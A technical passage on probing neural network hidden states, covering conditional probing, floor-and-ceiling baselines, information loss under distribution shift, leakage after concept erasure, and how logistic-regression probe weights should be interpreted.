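Training raised the probe's accuracy by 0.9 points at the first layer and 0.3 at the second. Hewitt and Liang argue that this comparison understates what the second layer learned. Words are harder to identify with a linear probe there than in the untrained network, yet the probe predicts real tags about as well from both, so they conclude that it must rely more on features that emerged in training. This is plausible, but accuracy on the random tags only measures how easily a probe can identify words, not how much a probe trained on real tags uses word identity.

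A random network is a more informative baseline for some properties than for others. In another experiment, Voita and Titov replaced all of ELMo's weights above the embedding layer with random matrices and measured description length with a neural probe. For part-of-speech tagging, the description length was 462 kilobits with the embeddings alone, 294 with the random network and 192 with ELMo's first trained layer. The random network saved 168 kilobits over the embeddings, compared with 270 for the trained layer. For labelling phrases (as noun phrases, verb phrases and so on), it saved only 68, compared with 579. Combining neighbouring words with random weights captures much of what context adds to part-of-speech tagging, but little of what it adds to phrase labelling.

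Both experiments kept the trained embeddings, so the difference measures what training added in the layers above them. A fully random network would be a weaker baseline and would probably make the effect of training look larger.

### Subtraction and conditional probing

Let $X$ be the hidden state, $Y$ the label and $B$ a baseline representation, such as the word's input embedding. A common practice is to train one probe on $X$ and another on $B$, then subtract their scores. With log loss as the score, Hewitt and colleagues show that this estimates

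$$I_V(X \to Y) - I_V(B \to Y) = H_V(Y \mid B) - H_V(Y \mid X).$$

The constant predictor's loss appears in both terms on the left and cancels. The result is how many more bits of usable information the hidden state provides than the baseline.

A hidden state can be less predictive than the baseline overall and still contain information the baseline lacks. *Conditional Probing and Usable Information* illustrates this with a sentence in which "record" occurs as both a noun and a verb. A probe on word embeddings gets 75 percent of the tags right, because it must give both occurrences the same tag. A hypothetical representation encodes a word's tag only when it differs from that word's usual tag, so a probe on it gets 25 percent right. Subtracting the baseline's accuracy from this gives −50 points, even though the representation contains exactly the information the embeddings lack.

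Hewitt and colleagues therefore propose conditional probing. One probe receives the baseline and the hidden state joined into a single vector. The other receives the baseline joined to a vector of zeros. The difference in their losses estimates

$$I_V(X \to Y \mid B) = H_V(Y \mid B) - H_V(Y \mid B, X).$$

In the "record" example, the joint probe gets everything right, and the gain is 25 points.

Log loss can also reveal a gain that accuracy misses. Suppose two witnesses report a fair coin flip, each right 90 percent of the time, with independent errors. Either report alone provides 0.53 bits, so the difference between their scores is zero. A logistic regression that receives both reports extracts 0.74 bits, which makes the conditional gain 0.21 bits. Its accuracy is still 90 percent, because it does no better than chance when the witnesses disagree. The second report helps by making the forecast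 more confident when they agree.

The conditional figure exceeds the subtracted one by

$$H_V(Y \mid X) - H_V(Y \mid B, X),$$

which is what the baseline adds to the hidden state. By optional ignorance, this is never negative. For an unrestricted reader, it would be zero whenever the hidden state determines the baseline, because the reader could then reconstruct $B$ from $X$. A linear reader may be unable to do so, and then the two methods disagree.

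### Part-of-speech results in bits

This difference affects comparisons between layers. In ELMo, subtracting the embedding probe gives 0.20 bits about coarse part-of-speech tags at the first contextual layer and 0.16 at the second. Conditional probing gives 0.22 and 0.20, which halves the first layer's lead. Both results conflict with the ranking by selectivity, which favoured the second layer, although Hewitt and Liang used a finer set of tags and a different corpus.

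The difference is clearer for RoBERTa. The table uses Hewitt and colleagues' held-out losses for the same coarse tags. A probe given only the embedding baseline has a loss of 0.336 bits, or 0.335 when it receives the baseline twice.

| RoBERTa layer | Loss from hidden state | Gain by subtraction | Loss from both | Conditional gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.145 | 0.191 | 0.141 | 0.194 |
| 4 | 0.117 | 0.219 | 0.109 | 0.226 |
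| 8 | 0.129 | 0.207 | 0.108 | 0.227 |
| 12 | 0.161 | 0.175 | 0.116 | 0.219 |

For parts of speech, the gain computed by subtraction falls by a fifth between layers 4 and 12, while the conditional gain falls by only 3 percent. The later layers mostly lose information that was already in the embeddings and keep what the network computed from context. For named entities and sentiment, conditioning on the embeddings made little difference to the pattern across layers.

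Estimation error can hide small differences. For sentiment at ELMo's first layer, the estimated conditional gain is 0.17 bits and the estimated subtracted gain is 0.18, although the true conditional gain cannot be smaller than the true subtracted gain. The joint probe also has more useful weights to learn than the baseline probe, so with few examples its held-out loss can be too high, which makes the estimated conditional gain too low.

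Conditional usable information still depends on the probe family. In the exclusive-or example, if the baseline is $x_1$ and the hidden state is $x_2$, it is zero for a linear probe and 1 bit for an unrestricted probe. It also depends on the baseline. RoBERTa's embeddings contain no information about neighbouring words, so a conditional gain over them includes anything a simple probe could have learned from those neighbours.

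### A floor and a ceiling

Garg defines the baseline by what the scientific question treats as too easy. It need not be part of the model. Let $T$ be the target, $I$ the full input and $O$ a restricted description of it, such as the letter sequences in a name. The floor is the best $R^2$ that a predictor can achieve from $O$, and the ceiling is the best it can achieve from $I$:

$$\rho_O^2 = 1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}[\mathrm{Var}(T \mid O)]}{\mathrm{Var}(T)}, \qquad \rho_I^2 = 1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}[\mathrm{Var}(T \mid I)]}{\mathrm{Var}(T)}.$$

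Garg calls the gap between them the headroom. The share of the headroom that a probe on the hidden state recovers is

$$\text{share} = \frac{\text{probe's } R^2 - \text{floor}}{\text{ceiling} - \text{floor}}.$$

A probe can score below the floor, which makes the share negative. If $O$ is empty and the input determines the target, the share equals the probe's $R^2$.

Garg's analysis of scGPT, a model trained on gene activity in single cells, shows how much the baseline can matter. The probe's target is a measure of precision that depends partly on how much a gene's activity varies between cells. In one dataset the probe scored 0.81, but a baseline using only sequencing depth (roughly, how thoroughly the experiment sampled each cell) scored 0.60. The ceiling was 0.97, so the probe recovered 57 percent of the gap between baseline and ceiling. In another dataset the probe scored only 0.57, but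 the baseline was 0.13 and the ceiling again 0.97, so it recovered 52 percent. The two percentages are close even though the raw scores differ greatly. The same normalisation can help when a change of data distribution lowers a probe's score.

The formula also works with log loss, where the share is the baseline's loss minus the probe's loss, divided by the baseline's loss minus the lowest loss achievable from the full input. But Garg uses accuracy for categorical labels, so those results can't be read as shares of the available bits.

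### Four published probing studies

Garg computed floors for four well-known studies of language-model probes. Each floor is the highest held-out score among several linear and nonlinear predictors trained on simple features of the inputs. The scores below are $R^2$ for places and accuracy for everything else.

| Target | Floor | Probe | Share of headroom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coordinates of world places (Llama-2-70B) | 0.61 | 0.91 | 77% |
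| Coordinates of New York City places (Llama-2-70B) | 0.33 | 0.36 | 4% |
| Othello squares as black, white or empty (linear probe) | 0.80 | 0.74 | −30% |
| Othello squares as mine, theirs or empty (linear probe) | 0.81 | 0.99 | 92% |
| Truth, after training on different topics | 0.49 | 0.97 | 94% |
| User's gender | 0.92 | 0.94 | 27% |
| User's age | 0.98 | 0.98 | 11% |

Gurnee and Tegmark reported that Llama-2 represents where places are. Garg's baseline predicts location using only sequences of two to four characters from each place's name. Spelling predicts a lot about location because names often contain a state, a borough or a number. The probes do much better than this baseline at world scale. In New York City, however, the 70-billion-parameter model's score is within the baseline's confidence interval, and the 7-billion-parameter model's score of 0.22 is below it. The larger model's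 higher score could mean that it forms a spatial model of the city, as Gurnee and Tegmark suggested larger models may do, or that it makes better use of spelling.

Li and colleagues trained a network, Othello-GPT, on sequences of moves in the board game Othello, then probed it for the state of the board. Players flip their opponent's discs by trapping them between their own, so the player who placed a disc may no longer own it. Garg's baseline records who placed a disc on each square and how long ago, but does not compute flips. It is 80 percent accurate, while a linear probe for black, white or empty is only 74 percent accurate.

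The floor in that comparison uses a nonlinear predictor, which could be unfair to a linear probe. Garg also ran a version with only linear predictors. The floor fell to 0.76, still above the probe, and adding the hidden state to the placement features changed accuracy by −0.001. So this network's hidden state gives a linear predictor essentially no information about absolute colour beyond where players put their discs.

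The result reverses when the labels are relative to the player whose turn it is, an encoding that Nanda and colleagues introduced in 2023. A linear probe then reaches 99 percent, and adding the hidden state to the placement features raises accuracy by 18 points. A black disc is "mine" on black's turns and "theirs" on white's, so recovering absolute colour requires an exclusive-or of the relative label and whose turn it is. A linear probe can't compute this even if both are linearly available.

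Garg built a text baseline from the words and short character sequences in Marks and Tegmark's true and false statements. It was near chance on most of their datasets but reached 0.99 and 0.97 on the two that compare numbers, where the number words are enough to predict the answer. We therefore learn little about truth from a probe trained and tested on one of these two datasets. But when trained on both, the text baseline was at chance on Spanish–English translations, while the published probes were 97 percent accurate, so the wording of the training statements can't explain the probes' accuracy on the translations.

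**User attributes.** Chen and colleagues reported probes that predict a user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status from Llama-2-Chat's hidden states with 94 to 98 percent accuracy. A classifier given only the wording of the conversations reaches 92 to 98 percent, and each published probe score is within the text classifier's 95 percent interval. GPT-3.5 and Llama-2-Chat generated the conversations by role-playing users with the given attributes, and the clues are in those users' messages. When the text classifier is trained on GPT-3.5's conversations and tested on Llama-2-Chat's, its accuracy falls to 76 to 90 percent, so it had partly learned the style of the model that wrote its training data.

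### Objections to floors and ceilings

The choice of baseline can change the result. The linear probe for absolute colour in Othello recovers 33 percent of the headroom if the baseline uses only the move number and the square, 24 percent if it also uses recent moves, and −30 percent if it uses who placed every disc. Garg recommends choosing the baseline before looking at the probe's score, and reporting a series of increasingly rich baselines if no single choice is natural. This makes it harder to pick a flattering baseline, but readers still have to decide which one matches the claim. For the claim that a network tracks flips, a baseline that uses who placed each disc but ignores flips seems right.

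A text floor also depends on the predictor used. In principle, the words and letters of a statement contain almost everything the language model received. The floor is low because a simple predictor can't learn geography or Spanish from a few thousand labelled examples. A stronger predictor or more data would raise it. If the predictor were itself a large language model, the floor for truth would presumably be close to the probe's score. Garg's floors therefore measure the information that particular simple predictors can extract from the text. The excess over a floor is what the language model's training or computation adds beyond that.

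The ceiling is often unknown. In Othello it is exactly 1, because the moves determine the board. For the other three studies, Garg could not estimate it and set it to 1, which can only understate a positive share. If the true ceiling for world places were 0.95, the 70-billion-parameter model's share would be 88 percent instead of 77. Underestimating the floor overstates the share. If a better spelling-based baseline reached 0.75, the share would be 64 percent with the ceiling at 1. These percentages are therefore rough, and comparing the raw score with the floor is safer.

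Normalisation is especially fragile when the headroom is small. For education, the published probe is only one percentage point below the floor, but its share of the headroom is −24 percent. Normalisation also fails when the floor is far below chance. A text classifier trained on statements that one number is larger than another gets every "smaller than" statement wrong, because the same wording cues predict the opposite label. Garg reports no share in such cases.

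A model can represent a concept even when a text baseline matches the probe. In Othello-GPT, a linear probe for absolute colour did worse than the placement baseline, but the network's hidden states contained nearly the whole board in relative form. Its next move was also legal in 99.94 percent of positions, which would be hard to achieve without taking flips into account.

The same caution applies to user attributes. Llama-2-Chat may represent a user's age even if a text classifier matches the probe's accuracy by counting words. Two classifiers with equal accuracy can still rely on different information, so a conditional probe measured in bits would be more informative than comparing their accuracies. But if the text alone gives 98 percent accuracy, even a conditional probe can find little additional information. Garg concludes that the published accuracies neither establish nor rule out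 an internal model of the user, and that testing for one would require conversations whose wording doesn't reveal the attribute.

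## What changes when the data distribution changes

Usable information is the difference between two log losses, each averaged over a joint distribution of hidden states and labels, so it depends on the dataset as well as the layer. Two researchers can probe the same layer of the same network for the same concept and correctly get different values because their inputs differ.

Take the earlier example in which the hidden state is a single number $x$ and the label is its absolute value.

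| Dataset | Values of $x$ | Best linear weight | Linear usable information |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 and 1, equally common | positive | 1 bit |
| B | 0 and −1, equally common | negative | 1 bit |
| A and B pooled | 0 half the time, 1 and −1 a quarter each | zero | 0 bits |

The same rule connects $x$ to the label in all three rows. In the pooled data, $x$ has a mean of zero for both labels, so no linear probe beats the constant predictor. A probe fitted on A and applied unchanged to B scores every −1 below every 0. Its AUROC is 0, although a linear probe fitted on B could extract a full bit.

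Estimates of usable information assume that the fitting data and the held-out data have the same distribution, as Frey and Ethayarajh point out in *Mecha-nudges for Machines* (2026). When the distributions differ, subtracting the probe's loss from the constant predictor's loss measures how well that one probe does on the new data, not how much information the new data contain.

### Transferred information and mismatch loss

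The source is the data used to fit a probe, and the target is the different data the probe is then applied to. A frozen probe keeps the weights and bias learned from the source, while a refitted probe learns new ones from the target. Let $L_T(f)$ be the log loss of a predictor $f$ on the target, $f_S$ the best probe for the source, $f_T$ the best probe for the target, and $c_T$ the best constant predictor for the target.

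The transferred information is the gain of the frozen probe over that constant, $L_T(c_T) - L_T(f_S)$. Adding and subtracting $L_T(f_T)$ gives

$$\underbrace{L_T(c_T) - L_T(f_S)}_{\text{transferred information}} = \underbrace{L_T(c_T) - L_T(f_T)}_{\text{target's usable information}} - \underbrace{\big[L_T(f_S) - L_T(f_T)\big]}_{\text{mismatch loss}}.$$

The target's usable information is never negative, because the probe family includes every constant predictor. The mismatch loss is never negative, because $f_S$ belongs to the family in which $f_T$ has the lowest target loss. The usable information minus the mismatch loss is negative whenever the mismatch loss is larger, and it has no lower limit, because a confident wrong prediction can add any number of bits to the loss.

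The identity doesn't include the source's usable information, so a large gain on the source doesn't guarantee anything about the target. Transferred information can't exceed the target's usable information, so a positive value is a lower bound on what a linear probe could extract from the target, but a negative value doesn't show that the target lacks usable information.

*An Information-theoretic Approach to Distribution Shifts* (Federici, Tomioka and Forré, 2021) derives a similar identity for predictors that aren't restricted to linear functions. It splits a predictor's excess loss on new data into the information about the label that the hidden state has lost and the predictor's error in using the hidden state. For a linear probe, we can split that error again into the part that even the best linear probe would incur and the mismatch loss.

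The data distribution can shift in two ways. In covariate shift, the input frequencies change. In concept shift, the label probabilities for a given input change. Covariate shift alone can hurt a linear probe. The best probe for the pooled data above has a weight of zero, so it gets no information from the inputs in dataset A, even though A is half of the data it was fitted on. An unrestricted predictor fitted on the same pooled data would predict A's labels perfectly.

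### A worked example

Suppose the labels are balanced and the hidden state contains two features, each coded 1 or −1. The core feature agrees with the label 80 percent of the time in both the source and target distributions. The unstable feature agrees with the label 95 percent of the time in the source but only 50 percent in the target. Given the label, the two features are independent.

Because the two features are independent, we can add their log odds. The best source probe therefore has a weight of $\ln(0.8/0.2) = 1.39$ on the core feature, $\ln(0.95/0.05) = 2.94$ on the unstable one, and no bias. The table shows how often each case occurs and the probe's loss in that case.

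| Features that agree with the label | Probability given to the correct label | Loss (bits) | Share of source | Share of target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 0.987 | 0.02 | 76% | 40% |
| Core only | 0.174 | 2.52 | 4% | 40% |
| Unstable only | 0.826 | 0.28 | 19% | 10% |
| Neither | 0.013 | 6.27 | 1% | 10% |

The probe's average loss is 0.23 bits on the source, so it gains 0.77 bits over the constant predictor. On the target its loss is 1.67 bits, so its gain falls to −0.67 bits. It does worse than always predicting 0.5 because the two cases where its loss is high made up 5 percent of the source but make up half of the target.

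A refitted probe uses only the core feature and ignores the unstable one. Its loss is 0.72 bits and its gain is 0.28 bits. The mismatch loss is therefore 1.67 − 0.72 = 0.95 bits, and the identity becomes −0.67 = 0.28 − 0.95.

This example involves concept shift, because when the core feature is 1 and the unstable one is −1, the probability of a positive label is 0.17 in the source and 0.80 in the target. Federici and colleagues prove that under concept shift no single predictor can be optimal on both distributions, and they give a lower bound on a predictor's combined excess loss. In this example the bound is 0.30 bits. A probe fitted on an equal mixture of source and target reaches it, with gains of 0.58 bits on the source and 0.17 on the target. The probe fitted on the source and then frozen has a combined excess loss of 0.95 bits.

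### Changed label frequencies

Sometimes the hidden states within each class stay the same and only the share of each class changes. Let $\pi_S$ and $\pi_T$ be the shares of positive labels in the source and target. By Bayes' rule, the log odds of a positive label given the hidden state become

$$\ln\frac{p_T(1 \mid h)}{p_T(0 \mid h)} = \ln\frac{p_S(1 \mid h)}{p_S(0 \mid h)} + \ln\frac{\pi_T}{1-\pi_T} - \ln\frac{\pi_S}{1-\pi_S}.$$

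The added terms don't depend on $h$, so if the source probe had the correct log odds, adding these terms to its bias makes it correct on the target. If the true log odds aren't linear in the hidden state, the best weights may change as well.

The witness in the earlier example is right 90 percent of the time, so a reader who learned from a fair coin gives every report a probability of 0.9. If the coin now lands heads 95 percent of the time, the reader's loss is still 0.47 bits, but the constant predictor's loss falls from 1 bit to 0.29. The transferred information is therefore −0.18 bits, although the new distribution has 0.115 bits of usable information. Raising the reader's bias term by $\ln 19 = 2.94$ recovers all 0.115 bits.

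The new label frequency can be estimated without target labels. If a classifier flags a share $r$ of the target examples, then

$$r = \pi_T \times \text{true-positive rate} + (1 - \pi_T) \times \text{false-positive rate},$$

and the two rates are known from the source. The witness reports heads 86 percent of the time, so $\pi_T = (0.86 - 0.10)/(0.90 - 0.10) = 0.95$. Lipton and colleagues developed a general version of this method, and Saerens and colleagues an earlier way of adjusting a classifier's probabilities to new label frequencies. Such corrections assume that the hidden states within each class haven't changed. In the worked example they have, and since the labels are balanced in both source and target, there is no change in frequency to correct.

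### Miscalibrated confidence

The probe's scores can also be too large or too small on the target. If the target's hidden states were twice as long as the source's but otherwise the same, every weighted sum would double. For the witness and a fair coin, the stated probability would rise from 0.90 to 0.988, and the gain would fall from 0.53 to 0.35 bits. Halving the weight would restore both to their original values.

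AUROC detects neither this problem nor a change in label frequencies, because it ignores the shares of the two classes and uses only the order of the scores. In the examples above, the witness's AUROC is always 0.90, but the transferred information ranges from −0.18 to 0.53 bits.

Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, found large effects of this kind on real probes. The probes flag harmful prompts, and their thresholds were set so that they also flagged about 1 percent of harmless prompts. Shire and Kim kept the prompts fixed and updated the language model, which also changes the joint distribution of hidden states and labels. Across 18 comparisons, AUROC changed by at most 0.0058, but in the worst case the share of harmless prompts flagged rose from 1.01 to 15.12 percent.

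Much of the change in the false-positive rate came from the average and spread of the scores. Across 63 comparisons, predictions based on the average and spread for harmless prompts after the update were within a factor of 1.5 of the actual change 90 percent of the time. This somewhat overstates the accuracy of the method, because the rate barely moved in most of the comparisons. In the 22 where it did move, 77 percent of the predictions were within that factor.

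### A wrong direction

Rescaling a probe's scores and shifting its bias can't change which combination of features the probe uses. In the worked example, multiplying the frozen probe's scores by 0.16, the best single factor on the target, lowers the loss from 1.67 to 0.95 bits. The probe then gains 0.05 bits, far below the refitted probe's 0.28 bits. The rest of the mismatch comes from the weight on the unstable feature, which should be zero. How a probe comes to rely on such a feature depends on the data it was fitted on.

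A probe fitted on one distribution can rank examples backwards on another. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) describes truth probes fitted on one task and applied without refitting to another, in which the model had to infer a fact instead of being told it. For one version of Gemma-9B, the original probe's AUROC fell to 0.282, below the chance level of 0.5, while probes refitted on the new task reached 1.000. The classes were still perfectly separable in the hidden states, so missing information can't explain the original probe's failure.

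However, refitting doesn't always give the more useful measurement. In another experiment in the same paper, probes were fitted on trials where the model dealt with an ally and scored on trials where it dealt with a rival. For one wording of the instructions, a probe refitted on that wording's ally trials and a probe frozen from a reference wording were both perfectly accurate on held-out ally trials. On the same set of rival trials, the refitted probe scored 0.080 and the frozen probe scored 0.986. The refitted probe had been fitted on data from the new wording, but not on rival trials. The identity above requires a probe refitted on the target distribution itself.

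The label's relation to the hidden state can also change because the hidden state omits information. In *Omitted Variable Bias in Language Models Under Distribution Shift*, Lin, Morency and Ben-Michael (2026) distinguish facts outside the text, such as who wrote or labelled it, from facts in the text that the model's representation has lost. Suppose the unstable feature tracks the label in texts from one website and is random in texts from another. If the hidden state doesn't record the website, changing the mix of websites changes the label probabilities for a given hidden state, even though nothing has changed within either site.

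A common remedy for distribution shift is to give more weight to source examples that resemble the target. Lin and colleagues point out that this corrects only for differences the representation captures. They derive a bound on the worst-case target loss that allows for omitted variables, but the bound depends on how strong those variables are, which the observed data can't determine. Someone with labelled target data can measure the mismatch directly.

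### Four measurements on the target

Measuring the log loss of four predictors on the same target test examples separates these causes:

1. the target's own best constant predictor;
2. the frozen probe;
3. the recalibrated probe, whose score is $az + b$, where $z$ is the frozen score and $a \ge 0$ and $b$ are fitted on target data;
4. the refitted probe.

For the worked example, the results are:

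| Predictor on the target | Log loss (bits) | Gain (bits) | Accuracy | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 1.00 | 0 | 50% | 0.50 |
| Frozen | 1.67 | −0.67 | 50% | 0.65 |
| Recalibrated | 0.95 | 0.05 | 50% | 0.65 |
| Refitted | 0.72 | 0.28 | 80% | 0.80 |

The recalibrated probe is still a logistic regression, so with unlimited data its loss can't be lower than the refitted probe's. Its loss also can't be higher than the constant predictor's, because setting $a = 0$ makes the probe constant. The 0.95 bits of mismatch loss therefore split into 0.72 bits that recalibration removes and 0.23 bits that only refitting removes.

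Of the 1.44-bit fall from 0.77 bits on the source to −0.67 on the target, 0.49 bits are a real loss of usable information, 0.72 come from miscalibration, and 0.23 come from the probe's wrong direction. Miscalibration does not affect AUROC, but the other two lower it. AUROC was 0.98 on the source, and the loss of information means that even a refitted probe would reach only 0.80 on the target. The frozen probe reaches 0.65 because its direction is also wrong.

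| Cause | Frozen probe's AUROC | Transferred information | What repairs it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changed label frequencies | unchanged | below the target's usable information | shifting the bias |
| Miscalibrated confidence | unchanged | below the target's usable information | rescaling the scores |
| Wrong direction | below the refitted probe's | below the target's usable information | refitting |
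| Less information in the target | usually falls, as does the refitted probe's | at most the target's reduced usable information | nothing, for this hidden state and probe family |

Fitting the bias $b$ alone before fitting it together with the scale $a$ separates a shift in the bias from a change of scale. The bias can shift because the label frequencies have changed or because an update to the network has moved every score by the same amount. Comparing the label frequencies directly shows whether they have changed.

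Recalibration needs far fewer labels than refitting because it fits only two parameters. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), a study of models for satellite and other geographic data, sets aside 400 examples to rescale the outputs of its linear probes. Recalibration can help separate the causes of a failed transfer only if its examples come from the target distribution.

Refitting a probe with thousands of weights requires many labeled examples from the target distribution. With too few, the refitted probe's held-out loss is too high, and some of the loss from mismatch is mistaken for missing information. The estimated mismatch loss, which is the frozen probe's loss minus the refitted probe's, can even be negative if the frozen probe was fitted on a large source dataset and the refitted probe on a small target dataset. Since the true mismatch loss can't be negative, a negative estimate is a sign of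 too few target labels.

### When the data contain less information

A refitted probe's score can fall because the network represents the concept less well on the new inputs or because the inputs contain less information about it. The four measurements can't distinguish these causes because they all start from the hidden state. Garg distinguished them in the study-combining task described earlier, where the best possible prediction from the inputs is known exactly.

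The probe predicts the logarithm of the total precision, which depends on each study's sampling error and on the hidden variation in the studies' true effects. In the original data, sampling error typically accounted for 31 percent of a study's variance. Garg then made the studies smaller and noisier, which raised sampling error's typical share to 71 percent and made the hidden variation harder to infer from the reported results.

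For the largest network, the probe's $R^2$ fell from 0.64 to 0.40 after the shift. The best $R^2$ possible from the full input (the ceiling) also fell, from 0.82 to 0.47, while the best possible from the sampling errors alone (the floor) rose only from 0.01 to 0.09. The probe therefore recovered 78 percent of the gap between floor and ceiling before the shift and 82 percent after it, although the drop in $R^2$ alone could suggest that the representation fails on unfamiliar data. When the probe predicted the hidden variation itself, its $R^2$ fell from 0.64 to 0.34, but its share of the gap hardly changed, from 84 to 85 percent.

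Garg's main probes include nonlinear ones, but a version with only linear predictors gave the same result. Adding the hidden state to the sampling errors improved $R^2$ by 0.58 before the shift and 0.31 after it. The linear headroom also fell by about half, from 0.62 to 0.33, so the share recovered stayed at 95 percent. The improvement in $R^2$ is the conditional gain of Hewitt and colleagues, and by itself it would suggest that the representation had lost about half its value.

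Garg appears to have refitted the probes after the shift, so these figures describe the information available in each regime and don't show that a frozen probe would have transferred. The network's prediction error had been within 3 percent of that of an ideal estimator that knows the hidden variation, and after the shift it was about twice as high. Some of that increase was unavoidable, because the hidden variation had become harder to infer. But the network may also have made worse use of information that a probe could still extract.

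Nobody knows the exact ceiling on a probe's score for natural text, so when a probe refitted on the target distribution scores lower, we usually can't tell whether the text contains less information about the label or the representation makes less of it linearly accessible. A text baseline refitted on the same distribution can at least show whether the surface wording has become less informative.

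### Averages over part of a dataset

Researchers often want to know how much information a layer provides for some part of a dataset, such as one topic or one group of users. A tempting shortcut is to fit one probe on all the data and average its gains over that part. The gain on a single example, called pointwise V-information, is

$$\log_2 f[h](y) - \log_2 \pi(y),$$

where $f$ is the best probe and $\pi(y)$ the frequency of label $y$, both for the full dataset. Its average over the full dataset is the usable information. Frey and Ethayarajh warn that its average over a subset is not the subset's usable information, because the subset has a different distribution from the data that determined $f$ and $\pi$.

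A pooled probe's average gain on one part of the data can be lower than that part's own usable information. In the worked example, we fitted one probe on an equal mixture of source and target. Its average gain was 0.58 bits on one half, which has 0.77 bits of usable information, and 0.17 bits on the other, which has 0.28 bits. The shortfall in each half is the pooled probe's mismatch loss.

The average gain over a subset can also overestimate the subset's usable information. In the example of the witness and the fair coin, if we select only the flips that landed heads, the average gain is still 0.53 bits. But the usable information in this subset is zero, because a predictor that always predicts heads is perfect on it.

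Such averages are still useful for finding where a pooled probe does well or badly. Measuring a subset's own usable information requires fitting both the probe and the constant predictor on that subset. Frey and Ethayarajh did this for Etsy product listings from before and after the release of ChatGPT. They fitted separate models for each period to measure how much usable information a listing's text contains about whether an AI agent would select the product. This information increased by 0.143 bits after the release.

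### A concept erased overall but readable within groups

The pooled dataset at the start of this section had zero linear usable information, although its two halves had 1 bit each. The same thing can happen after concept erasure, because LEACE equalises the class means in the pooled data but not within groups.

He and colleagues studied this in November 2026 with 19,237 chest X-rays. The concept to erase was whether the patient had a chest tube, which reveals past treatment. The groups were images with and without a collapsed lung, the diagnosis the shared data were meant to support. Chest tubes and collapsed lungs are strongly associated, and a collapsed lung appears in 88 percent of the images with a tube but only 11 percent of those without.

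These rates make a simple example possible. Let $w$ be 1 for a collapsed lung and $z$ be 1 for a tube, with 0 otherwise, and suppose that the edited hidden state is the single number

$$x = w - 0.77\,z.$$

The mean of $x$ is 0.11 both for images with a tube (0.88 − 0.77) and for images without one, so a linear probe for the tube gains nothing on the pooled data. But among images with the same diagnosis, $x$ is always 0.77 lower if there is a tube, so a linear probe can detect the tube perfectly.

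The general explanation is a decomposition of the covariance between the edited hidden state $h'$ and the concept. If a share $q$ of the images show a collapsed lung, then

$$\mathrm{Cov}(h', z) = \underbrace{(1-q)\,c_0 + q\,c_1}_{\text{within groups}} + \underbrace{q(1-q)(\mu_1 - \mu_0)(\rho_1 - \rho_0)}_{\text{between groups}},$$

where $c_w$ is the covariance within a diagnosis group, $\mu_w$ the group's mean hidden state and $\rho_w$ the share of its images with a tube. LEACE makes the left side zero. If the groups still differ both in their means and in how common tubes are, the between-group term isn't zero, so the within-group term has to cancel it. At least one group must therefore still contain linear information about the tube.

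In the experiment, the edited hidden states still held information about the tube beyond what the diagnosis provides. When a classifier also received the diagnosis and had to tell tube from no tube among images that shared it, its AUROC was 0.771. Two other checks had suggested otherwise. A linear probe for the tube was at chance on the data used to fit the eraser, as it always is after LEACE. On new patients, the best classifier that He and colleagues trained on the edited hidden states reached an AUROC of 0.804, below the 0.886 achievable from the diagnosis alone.

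Most of that came from a nonlinear classifier, which LEACE isn't designed to stop. Logistic regression reached 0.606 within groups, though some of this could be because the eraser fit new patients imperfectly. To check, the team also fitted the eraser on the images being released. Logistic regression still reached 0.564 and 0.530 in the two groups, so the linear leak is real but small.

In the same check, a variant of LEACE that equalises the means within each diagnosis group brought the two values down to 0.502 and 0.483. It also kept the diagnosis more linearly readable than LEACE did. In the main experiment, a linear probe for a collapsed lung had an AUROC of 0.907 before editing, 0.731 after LEACE and 0.865 after the variant. However, after the variant, a linear probe can again predict the tube in the pooled data through its association with the diagnosis. No edit can avoid this trade-off,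 because the decomposition rules out zero covariance both overall and within every group as long as the diagnosis stays linearly readable and associated with the tube.

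## What a probe learns from the data it was fitted on

A frozen probe can fail on new data where a refitted probe succeeds, because the frozen probe's weights combine the hidden state's features in a way that suits only the data it was fitted on. We can see where those weights come from by solving a simple case exactly.

### The direction logistic regression finds

Suppose the hidden states of each class follow a Gaussian (bell-curve) distribution. The classes have different means, $\mu_1$ and $\mu_0$, but share a covariance matrix $\Sigma$, which records how much each entry varies within a class and how the entries vary together. If a share $\pi$ of the labels are positive, Bayes' rule gives the log odds of a positive label as

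$$\ln\frac{p(1\mid h)}{p(0\mid h)} = \ln\frac{\pi}{1-\pi} - \tfrac12 (h-\mu_1)^\top\Sigma^{-1}(h-\mu_1) + \tfrac12 (h-\mu_0)^\top\Sigma^{-1}(h-\mu_0).$$

Multiplying out the last two terms produces $h^\top\Sigma^{-1}h$ twice with opposite signs, so it cancels. Writing $\delta = \mu_1 - \mu_0$ for the difference between the class means, we get

$$\ln\frac{p(1\mid h)}{p(0\mid h)} = \delta^\top \Sigma^{-1} h + \text{constant}.$$

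This is a weighted sum plus a bias, so one logistic regression outputs exactly the true probabilities. No predictor has a lower log loss, and with enough data training finds this one. Its weights are

$$w = \Sigma^{-1}\delta.$$

If the classes had different covariances, the squared terms would not cancel, and logistic regression would settle on a linear compromise.

When the entries are uncorrelated within each class, each entry's weight is the difference between its class means divided by its variance, so an entry with no mean difference gets a weight of zero. When entries are correlated, an entry with no mean difference can still get a large weight. *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging* (Haufe, Meinecke et al., 2013) illustrates this with brain recordings. One channel picks up the signal of interest plus the heartbeat, and another picks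 up only the heartbeat. The best classifier subtracts the second channel from the first, so both channels get equally large weights even though the second contains nothing about the signal. In another of the paper's examples, the best classifier gives a channel with no class difference twice the weight of the channel that has one. A large weight in a probe therefore doesn't show that the corresponding entry of the hidden state differs between the classes.

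Haufe and colleagues recover the class difference by multiplying the weights by the covariance matrix, which here gives $\Sigma w = \delta$. A difference-of-means probe instead leaves out the covariance from the start and scores each hidden state by $\delta \cdot h$. Marks and Tegmark call this a mass-mean probe. They proposed it because logistic regression can miss the direction along which a network represents truth. If another feature's direction overlaps with the truth direction, logistic regression tilts its weights to reduce the interference.

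### A correlation that reverses

To compare the two directions, we need the AUROC of a score $w \cdot h$. For these Gaussian classes, the gap between the scores of a random positive and a random negative example is itself Gaussian, with mean $w \cdot \delta$ and variance $2\,w^\top\Sigma w$. The AUROC is the chance that this gap is positive,

$$\text{AUROC} = \Phi\!\left(\frac{w\cdot\delta}{\sqrt{2\,w^\top\Sigma w}}\right),$$

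where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of a standard Gaussian.

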